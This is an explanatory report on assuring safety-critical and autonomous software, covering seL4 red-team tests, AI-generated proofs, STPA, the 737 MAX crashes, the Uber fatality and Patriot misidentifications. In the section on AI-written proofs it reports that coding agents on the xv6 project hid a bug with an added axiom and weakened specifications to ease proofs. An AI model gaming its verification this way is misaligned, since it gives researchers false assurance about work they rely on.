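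The helicopter's flight computer flew it, and its mission computer communicated with the ground and ran the camera. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* reports that, at the start, a red team of professional hackers broke into the original software within an hour. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* adds that the hackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

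Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding. They put seL4 on the mission computer and divided its software into isolated partitions. They rewrote critical parts in Ivory, a language that prevents many memory errors, and left the old camera software in its own partition. They also used a model checker to verify that the helicopter would not obey a ground station that lacked the necessary authority.

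Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, says that the red team had the source code and documents and attended design meetings. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) says that the team had six weeks for one round of attacks. When those attacks failed, the team received full control of the camera's partition and could run any code there, but it couldn't break out of the partition or disrupt the flight.

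In February 2017 the engineers repeated the test in the air, with a safety pilot aboard (DARPA says two pilots). The attacks included malicious camera software meant to change the route and a virus delivered by USB stick. They compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew safely and the pilot never touched the controls. In its final report, the red team said the vehicles resisted most forms of attack to a degree "rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems".

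DARPA goes too far in saying that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in the camera partition. The developers had proofs about the kernel and some of the code connecting the partitions, but *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the argument from these proofs to the security of the whole system was still informal. The flight computer ran a commercial operating system that had not been formally verified. The designers also excluded radio jamming and attackers who had stolen an authorised user's identity from the threats they considered. Still, a skilled team with inside knowledge repeatedly failed to break out of the camera partition, which is strong evidence that the isolation worked.

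Isolation would settle one mission question about the invented aircraft, namely whether the video recorder can write to memory that the flight controls use. It wouldn't settle whether the aircraft might land on people, because the flight software has to act on what the landing camera reports, and even a perfectly isolated camera can report something false.

DARPA has continued this work. Its SafeDocs programme produced tools for building verified parsers, the routines that read incoming data, and PROVERS aims to help engineers without specialist training use proofs. In January 2025, CISA and its partners named formal methods as one way to close the software understanding gap. But a month later, *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon had adopted few of DARPA's tools. DARPA says the tools take expertise to use and are less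 polished than ordinary ones.

### Proofs written by AI

AI is well suited to writing proofs because a wrong proof does no harm if the checker rejects it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a language model as a tireless but fallible source of candidates for a strict checker.

Language models' success rates at proving programs correct have risen quickly. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications and asked ordinary language models to write programs that met them, with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. On the narrower task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year. By October 2026, CoCo-Prover, a system that shares the work among several AI agents, had solved up to 100 percent of the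 problems on two of five Lean benchmarks, and it cost up to 30.9 percent less than the strongest competitor (*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, 2026).

Proofs about real systems were harder for AI at first. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that neither Gemini 3 Pro nor GPT-5.1 could prove a theorem from the seL4 project. In July, *The Prover Is the Judge* described verified security software that AI agents had written, and estimated that this level of assurance now cost 20 to 40 times less.

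The most impressive project so far is probably a proof of xv6, a small operating system used in teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code agents to verify its 6,657-line kernel and several programs that run on it. The proof applies to the executable and covers concurrent processors, interrupts and power failures. It took 102 days, including building the framework, and is 1.6 million lines long. The researchers also found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

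The xv6 proof took two authors 102 days, which is less than one person-year, while the seL4 proof took 11 person-years. The comparison is rough, because the projects proved different things and the newer one had better tools to build on. In April 2025 Heiser did not expect anyone to verify a system like seL4 with significantly less effort any time soon, but the xv6 result suggests he was too pessimistic.

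### What a proof leaves open

The specification may be wrong or incomplete. Heiser gives the example of a sorting function whose specification might require the result to have the right length, be in order and contain only numbers from the original list. A function that turns [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1] meets all three requirements but is still wrong, because it has replaced a 1 with a 0. For the invented aircraft, "never land on a person" is much harder to specify, since nobody can define exactly what a person looks like to a camera. This is one reason neural networks are hard to verify.

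The main theorem about xv6 also doesn't guarantee that the system will respond. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the theorem rules out any other output, apart from listed errors, but it would still hold if the computer printed nothing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to check that it responds.

A proof about hardware is only as reliable as the hardware model it uses. The xv6 project relied on an official model of the RISC-V processor design, and the researchers found a bug in that too, which let one processor restore access to memory that another had just withdrawn. They corrected the model and compared it with an emulator, a physical circuit board and a simulated processor, but these comparisons are tests and can miss errors.

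Some behaviour lies outside the model. The seL4 proofs don't rule out a program learning secrets from how long another one takes to run, and the xv6 proof doesn't cover leaks between programs at all. Translating a program into another language to prove things about it can also change its meaning. *AutoSpec* (2026) warns of this when AI does the translating. Its remedy is a fixed, mechanical translation from the programming language Rust into Lean.

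Nobody will read 1.6 million lines of proof, but people who trust the checker need to read only the final theorem and the axioms, which are the statements the proof takes for granted. During the xv6 project, one agent failed to notice a bug, changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid the problem. Other agents weakened specifications to make them easier to prove.

The researchers initially missed a serious gap in their theorem about crash recovery. The theorem assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh disk every time, so it proved nothing about recovering files. An agent had recorded this in a long project document, but the researchers hadn't read it in full and learned of the gap only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

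People also had to do most of the design. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote instructions about three times as long as their paper. They found the agents good at completing proofs but poor at choosing useful abstractions or working out how concurrent tasks should share data. Several times an agent spent days producing lemmas without getting closer to a proof, and the researchers had to discard the work and state the goal more precisely.

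An existing program can serve as the specification, which saves writing a separate one. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes agents that write a faster version of a program and prove that it behaves the same as the original. The proof therefore also guarantees that the new version keeps any mistakes in the original. If someone had rewritten Ariane 4's conversion code this way, the new version would have failed on Ariane 5 too.

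## Finding dangers that arise when correct parts interact

Even if engineers prove that the invented aircraft's camera and landing software both meet their specifications, the aircraft could still mistake a broken camera for an empty site. This would happen if the camera specification calls for a count of −1 when the camera is broken, and the landing specification treats only counts above zero as people. Neither team could find a mistake in its own program, because the danger comes from what each team assumed about the other's work.

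### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A system can do harm even when every part works. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their *STPA Handbook*, describe a day when rental cars brought Washington state's car ferries to a standstill. A local company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, and tow trucks had to haul the cars off at the other end.

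In another of their cases, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the weapons software could substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a better-placed live missile instead.

NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 for a similar reason. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Those sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. NASA had no contact with the lander during its descent, so investigators could only call this the most probable cause.

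### Searching for failures

Engineers usually look for dangers with methods that predate most of this software. One is the fault tree, which starts with an accident and works down to the combinations of events that could cause it. For the invented aircraft to land on a person, the camera might have to miss the person and the operator might have to accept the site. If each happens independently once in 1,000 landings, both happen once in a million. But if the operator judges the site from the same camera's picture, long grass could hide the person from both. In the worst case, the operator misses everyone the camera misses, and the true figure is one in 1,000.

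In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers work upwards from the parts, listing each one, asking how it could fail and tracing what would follow. In one version, they score each failure from 1 to 5 for how severe it is, how probable it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores to decide which failures to deal with first.

These methods suit parts that wear out or break. Leveson and Thomas object that the methods assume a part behaves the same alone as in the whole system, and that accidents start with a failure. An analyst listing the ways a leg sensor could fail might well leave out a signal that healthy sensors were known to give. The objection is fair, but it doesn't rule the methods out. A fault tree for the lander could have included "touchdown signal arrives too early", though the method would have given the analyst little help in thinking of it.

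### Treating safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is a method for finding dangerous commands, whether or not anything has failed. A controller, which can be a program, a person or an organisation, gives commands and receives feedback about their effects. It chooses commands using a process model, its internal picture of the current situation.

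*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) shows how the lander crashed. The computer receives a touchdown signal while the lander is still in the air, changes its process model to "on the ground", and disables the engines. That command would have been correct if the lander had been on the ground.

The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part and what feedback comes back.
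3. List the conditions in which each command, or its absence, would be unsafe.
4. Find the scenarios that could produce those unsafe commands, or stop a safe command from taking effect.

### MCAS and the two crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose further up when it was already high. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

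The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains how MCAS worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It took the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, from one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

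On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but not fully towards the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On the previous flight, a different crew had the same problem in the same aircraft. They used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, which moves the stabilizer, then moved the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand and landed safely.

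On 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right sensor's. After two MCAS commands, the crew used the cutout switches, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told pilots to do after the first crash. The stabilizer was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Flight data suggest that they later reconnected the electric trim. They used it briefly twice, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

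### The four steps applied to MCAS

The loss to prevent is the death of people on the aircraft or on the ground. One hazard is that the aircraft descends and the pilots can't level it. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to describe hazards as states of the whole system. "Faulty sensor" is a possible cause, and listing it as the hazard would draw attention away from other causes. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that the pilots must always be able to level the aircraft.

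A simplified control structure has two controllers that can both move the stabilizer.

| Controller | What it can command | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | The elevator (a hinged surface on the stabilizer) through the column; the stabilizer through switches or a hand wheel | Displays, alarms, the force on the column, the movement of the trim wheel, manuals and training |
| MCAS | The stabilizer | One angle sensor, the flap position and whether the autopilot is on |

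Even this sketch shows that the pilots have to notice and correct what MCAS does, but no display identifies MCAS as the cause of the movement. The analyst then goes through the ways the nose-down command could be unsafe.

| Type of unsafe command | Example for MCAS |
|---|---|
| Not given | The wing is close to stalling and MCAS does not lower the nose |
| Wrongly given | MCAS lowers the nose when the real angle is normal |
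| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | MCAS repeats the command before the pilots have undone the last one |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The stabilizer moves so far that the elevator can't hold the nose up |

The same analysis applies to the pilots' commands. The cutout switches stop MCAS, but pilots who use them before they finish correcting the stabilizer must do the rest by hand. This takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the farther the stabilizer is from its proper position. A correct action can therefore be dangerous if taken too early, and the Ethiopian crew faced this problem.

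The last step is to look for causes. MCAS might lower the nose at a normal angle of attack because its sensor reads too high and it doesn't compare that reading with the other sensor's. The pilots might be slow to stop it because the same false reading makes the control column shake and sets off speed and altitude warnings. They might not recognise what is moving the stabilizer because nobody has told them about MCAS.

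These scenarios suggest changes to the design, such as comparing the sensors and limiting repeated commands. FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the redesigned aircraft. The new software compares both sensors and lowers the nose only once each time the angle becomes too high.

### What Boeing, the regulator and the pilots did not know

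After the second crash, the FAA asked a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the flight controls. The panel's findings, in JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), show that each group lacked something it needed to know. (JATR stands for Joint Authorities Technical Review.)

Boeing's engineers did not know how pilots would react to the whole failure. They assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one to notice the problem and three to act. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabilizer would move only a little over one degree in that time. The assumed times came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. JATR found no research to support them, and a NASA study of airline pilots found substantially longer response times, even for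 events the pilots expected.

Boeing tested an unwanted MCAS command in a simulator, but the NTSB found that the testers had moved the stabilizer directly instead of feeding MCAS a false angle-of-attack reading. The pilots therefore experienced none of the other alarms that a false reading would set off. Boeing rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

It also concluded that several unwanted commands were no worse than one, because the pilots would fully correct each one. A nine-second command at MCAS's speed moves the stabilizer about 2.4 degrees. If the pilots undo only 1.5 degrees each time, four commands leave the stabilizer 3.6 degrees out of position.

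Boeing's analysis of combined failures missed the failure that caused both crashes, a single false reading from an angle sensor. Boeing had analysed only the case it considered worst, in which one angle sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. That case was already catastrophic, so the company did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, and it never examined what a single false reading would do with MCAS installed.

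Boeing originally designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during development. According to the NTSB, pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after this change and kept the same rating. But the JATR found no documented safety analysis of the later versions of the software, including the one that went into service.

The FAA's specialists did not understand MCAS in enough detail to challenge any of this. Boeing had spread the description over several documents, and these did not make clear which inputs MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees.

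The rules for modified aircraft made the omission easier. They required Boeing to examine each change and whatever the change affected. MCAS relied on the angle sensors but did not affect them, and they were the same as on the previous model, so the review did not cover them. JATR recommended that future reviews also cover the parts that affect a change.

Before the first crash, the pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had described it in a draft of the operating manual but removed the description in early 2016, around the time it extended MCAS to low speeds. As a result, the FAA board that assessed pilot training did not fully understand MCAS. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, lists the missing guidance as one of nine contributing factors.

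An engineer using the older methods could have found the danger in the 737 MAX, because a sensor did fail and the engineer only had to ask what one false angle reading would do to the finished aircraft. JATR called the case a missed opportunity to use established fail-safe techniques, though it also wanted new methods for finding interactions. The crashes are a strong reason to analyse a function as a whole, including the people who have to respond to it. They are weaker evidence that only STPA could have found the problem, especially since anyone applying it now already knows what went wrong.

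### How the methods compare

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts weren't told about, and only STPA found the cause. This is a good test because the analysts can't steer towards a known answer. But Leveson invented STPA and Thomas helped develop it, and they give no figures for these comparisons in the introduction to their handbook.

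In a controlled experiment, 21 university students applied fault trees, failure modes analysis and STPA to antilock brakes, train doors and an aircraft collision avoidance system. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements, but it took these beginners longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use. The experiment is useful evidence about learning a method, but we can infer little from it about what experienced engineers would find in a large system.

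In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied failure modes analysis to a car's forward collision avoidance system and compared the results with an earlier STPA of the same system. The two methods gave similar results, which is evidence against the claim that STPA always finds many more causes. In *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021) preferred STPA to functional hazard analysis, in which analysts consider what would happen if each function went wrong. Each study covered a single case, so the analysts' skill may have affected the results as much as the method did.

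These studies mostly evaluate what analysts write down, and a longer list of causes may contain more trivial ones. None of them shows whether STPA prevents more accidents. This evidence seems to justify adding STPA to the older methods where software and people share control, but not replacing them.

### Cost, judgement, probabilities and knowing when to stop

STPA can take a lot of work. If the invented aircraft has 40 commands, the four types of unsafe command give 160 combinations to consider. Checking each in ten flight conditions makes 1,600 checks, before anyone looks for causes. Leveson and Thomas reply that engineers should start with a rough control structure early in the design, when changes are cheap, and add detail later. This approach helps a developer more than an assessor who receives a finished aircraft.

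The results also depend on how well the analyst who draws the control structure knows the system. An analyst who doesn't know that the angle sensor feeds both MCAS and the pilots' alarms won't find the scenario that links them. The method tolerates some mistakes. If an analyst labels a command as feedback, for instance, the search for causes should still reveal what happens when it is late or missing. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck. A fixed format makes gaps easier to see, but it won't reveal a connection that nobody on the team knows about.

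Basic STPA gives no probabilities, so it can't show whether the invented aircraft will have fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10 million hours. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people don't fail at random the way worn parts do. This is only partly right, because the inputs a program receives in service vary unpredictably.

Their warning about false precision is more convincing. One type of MCAS failure had a limit of one in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range, so a failure chance of one in 10,000 was enough to meet the limit. JATR thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation. An assessor who only needs to decide what to fix first can rank the scenarios by the losses they lead to. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2023) also offers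 optional extensions to the method and discusses the priority scores used in failure modes analysis.

STPA also has no clear stopping point. Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe command are provably complete, but this doesn't limit how many conditions or causes an analyst might consider. Thomas intends the formal scenarios to help reviewers check for completeness too. Reviewers can confirm that the team has considered every command and feedback path in the diagram, but if the diagram leaves out a sensor, the analysis can look finished without considering what happens when that sensor is wrong.

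## Why autonomous systems are harder to predict and assess

MCAS could only move the stabilizer, so an analyst could list the ways that command might be unsafe. The invented aircraft's command to land is just as simple, but an analyst who knows the command still knows very little about where the aircraft will come down. The software chooses among the places its camera can see, often while flying over ground that none of its engineers has visited. A system is autonomous to the extent that it chooses among actions without a person directing each choice.

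A thermostat also acts without anyone directing it, but it only has to respond to one number, the temperature of the room. The aircraft may meet crops, laundry, children who run towards it because it brings food, and many things its designers would never think of. The designers can't write down the right response to each, so they train a component on examples instead.

### A program with no rules to read

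The landing-site detector is a neural network. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel in the camera's picture by numbers called weights, adds up the results and replaces any negative total with zero. It then repeats this kind of arithmetic on the totals many times. The final result is a single number, and the aircraft treats the site as occupied if that number is high enough.

A training program sets the weights automatically. Engineers collect photographs and label each one "person" or "clear". The program runs the network on them, measures how wrong its answers are, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this until most of the answers are right. A detector may have tens of millions of weights, and hardly any of them mean anything on their own.

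An analyst who finds the −1 in the camera software can explain the danger and remove it by changing a line or two. But when the detector classifies a photograph of a crouching man as clear, an analyst usually can't identify the weights responsible. Retraining the network to get that photograph right may make it wrong about others.

The photographs also have to serve as the specification, but they define the right answer only for the pictures in the collection. If none of them shows a person sheltering under a tarpaulin, the correct behaviour for that case is unspecified, and there is nothing to verify the detector against.

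### Separating the sources of uncertainty

The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons listed ways such a weapon could fail. According to a summary at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), these included jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations, as well as faults in the system itself. For the invented aircraft, it helps to separate five kinds of uncertainty, because work that reduces one may not reduce another.

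| What is uncertain | Example | What would reduce the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The code | The camera software stores −1 after a fault | Reading, static analysis, proof |
| The learned component | The detector misses people who are lying down | Tests on many new labelled pictures |
| The environment | The rotors raise more dust than they did at the test site | Measuring conditions where the aircraft will fly |
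| Other machines | Two aircraft choose the same clearing | Tests with several aircraft at once |
| The operator | After 200 good sites, the operator approves the next one at a glance | Long trials with ordinary operators |

Even a perfect proof about the code would not change the other four rows. The last two are especially difficult because other machines and operators change their behaviour in response to the aircraft. For example, an enemy who learns that the aircraft avoids people can keep it from landing by placing human dummies on the landing site.

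### The same detector in dust

Suppose the detector picks a dangerous site in 0.01 percent of landings in clear air and in 5 percent of landings in dust. Where the service first tests it, 1 percent of landings are dusty, so the overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.06%

The service then moves the aircraft to a drier region, where 20 percent of landings are dusty:

0.80 × 0.01% + 0.20 × 5% ≈ 1%

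The failure rate has risen about seventeenfold, although nobody has changed a line of code or a single weight.

Only about ten of the first 1,000 test landings would have been in dust, and there was a 55 percent chance that the testers would see no failures in all 1,000. If they had deliberately flown 59 landings in dust, they would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

Testers who know both rates can recalculate the total for any mixture of clear air and dust, but they can't account for a condition they didn't think to separate from the others. If the detector also works badly in fresh snow, and no snow fell during the tests, the 0.06 percent figure doesn't reflect that weakness.

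### From operating conditions to service

An assessor can make the problem smaller by fixing the operating conditions, which are the environments, inputs and uses the aircraft is meant for. These might include daylight, wind below 30 kilometres an hour and enough visibility to see the ground from 50 metres up. Each limit has to be something a person or a sensor can measure. With a limit such as "normal weather", nobody would know when the aircraft had gone outside it.

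Testers then choose scenarios within those conditions. Suppose six conditions matter, such as dust, light, wind, slope, the colour of the ground and a person's posture. If each has five settings, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. A statistician can choose 25 test landings that include every pair of settings, such as thick dust with a low sun. The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) recommends this kind of planning, known as design of experiments, in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). But any three conditions have 125 combinations of settings, and 25 landings can include at most 25 of them, so at least four-fifths of the three-way combinations go untested.

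Testers have to run most of the remaining combinations in a simulator and check the simulator against real flights. Suppose it predicts that the detector will fail in 1 percent of dusty landings. The testers set out heated mannequins, fly 200 real landings in dust and count ten failures instead of the predicted two. If the simulator were correct, a result that bad would occur less than once in 10,000 such sets of landings, so the simulated dust must be too easy for the detector and needs correcting. DOT&E accepts that live tests can't cover every combat scenario, and wants testers to keep comparing simulations with physical tests for as long as they use the simulations.

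Once the simulator is good enough, a search program can use it to look for failures. The program moves the sun, thickens the dust or turns the person sideways, and keeps the changes that bring the detector closer to a mistake. This finds failures much faster than random sampling, but it doesn't give a failure rate because the scenarios aren't a random sample.

Field tests then show whether the whole aircraft, with its real operators, behaves as the simulator predicted. After that, the service has to keep comparing its records with the plan's assumptions. If 10 percent of landings are dusty when the plan assumed 1 percent, the original failure estimate no longer applies, and the service may be able to find this out before anyone is hurt. A run-time monitor, a small program that monitors a complex one, can also check some conditions during flight.

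### What verification and interpretability can establish

Some tools can prove things about a neural network, using the same kind of range arithmetic that static analysers apply to ordinary code. Take a toy detector with two inputs between 0 and 1, the contrast *c* between a shape and the ground and the glare *g*. Its weights give

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*c* − *g*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *g* − *c*)

score = *h*₁ − *h*₂

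and it reports a person if the score is at least 0.5. In one photograph of a person, *c* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.3. To find out whether small changes could hide the person, let each input vary by up to 0.1 either way. Then *h*₁ lies between 1.0 and 1.6. The largest possible value of *g* − *c* is −0.3, so *h*₂ is always 0. The score never falls below 1.0, which proves that the toy detector reports a person for every one of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

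If dust reduces the contrast from 0.8 to 0.3, the score also falls to 0.3, and the detector reports a clear site. The proof is still correct because it covers only changes of up to 0.1, and the dust changed the contrast by 0.5. If an engineer widened the range to include the effect of the dust, the statement would be false and the tool would fail to prove it.

For larger networks, simple ranges cause many false alarms. Exact methods avoid these by treating each "replace a negative with zero" step as two separate cases, but 300 such steps could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues found a way to skip most of these cases and used it to check experimental networks of that size for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The networks took only five inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, so the researchers could state exact rules. One such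 rule was that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Verifiers have since handled much larger image networks, mostly to show that small changes to a given picture don't alter the answer. They still can't verify "never miss a person", because that rule has no exact specification.

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network has learned and how it reaches an answer. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. Their explanation method highlighted the snow, which showed that the classifier was making little use of the animals. A similar result for the landing detector would be a good reason to reject it.

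A reassuring explanation is weaker evidence. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random numbers and found that some popular explanation methods still highlighted much the same parts of the picture. More recent methods trace calculations inside the network. When Anthropic researchers used this approach on one of the company's language models in 2025, they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These tools can help testers decide what to try next, but an assessor needs to know everything that could make the detector report that a site is clear, and a partial explanation can't provide that.

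### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did in that time.

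| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
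| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it stopped using those positions whenever the object's classification changed. It therefore kept discarding the positions that showed the woman was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

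The software classified the situation as an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the software's braking limit. The designers had not provided for hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking to the limit 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 miles an hour, if the brakes had responded at once.

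The operator was the main safeguard, and she was looking down towards her phone, as she had for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one. It also called such distraction a typical effect of supervising automation, so the company should have planned for it. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

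Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its emergency braking on. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is less impressive because the engineers who revised the software already knew about the crash.

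Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, but those trips did not reveal what would happen when a person pushing a bicycle crossed away from a crosswalk. Assessors could have exposed the danger much earlier by asking what happened to an object's recorded movement when the software changed the object's classification. The designers had chosen a rule that discarded the earlier movement data, and an assessor could have found that rule without knowing how the car recognised objects.

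### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot air defense system, which had failed to fire at Dhahran in 1991, fired on friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The battery's display showed a missile coming straight at the battery's crew, and the Tornado did not answer their electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The UK Ministry of Defence found that the battery's crew had followed their rules for self-defence. According to FlightGlobal, they were newly trained, had up to 50 tracks to monitor and had less than a minute to decide whether to fire.

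Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the contributing factors included the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment, loose rules of engagement and broad criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the criteria covered missiles from all over the world. Unlike the landing detector, the Patriot followed criteria that people had written and could have read. Its behaviour was still hard to predict because it depended on what flew past, whether other equipment responded and how much the crew trusted the display.

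Some of the danger was already known. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) found that the software had misclassified what it tracked in a series of operational tests. Upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the Army did not cover it in training, where it taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the identification equipment had also performed badly in many exercises.

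The board counted about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft and nine engagements of enemy missiles. US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, an error rate of about 0.005 percent of flights. But they fired on only 11 targets in all, so 18 percent of their engagements were against their own side. An assessor who saw only the first percentage might have approved the system. The board also pointed out that about 60 batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny chance of error each time could produce a disaster.

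The board judged that the Patriot succeeded in eight of its nine engagements against missiles, and probably in the ninth. Its designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, in which a largely automatic response makes sense, but in Iraq nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The board recommended giving operators more control, which helps only if they have time to decide and information that the software lacks. The Tornado's crew died because the Patriot's operators had neither. In 2005 DOT&E called for testing the Patriot on simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

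### What US rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. It was first issued in November 2012, and the latest version as of March 2026 dates from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Under that version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must show that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or request further instructions.

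The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised defences that protect bases from sudden attacks are exempt, as the Patriot of 2003 probably would have been. The directive also doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, so it wouldn't apply to the invented aircraft, even though that aircraft could kill people.

It is hard to judge how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. Breaking Defense described the 2023 revision as a clarification, with a new flowchart and working group but no major new limits. Later that year the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Just Security noted in July 2026 that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous only because policy forbids the use of their full autonomy. An assessor should therefore examine what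 the software can do, whatever category the programme has put it in.

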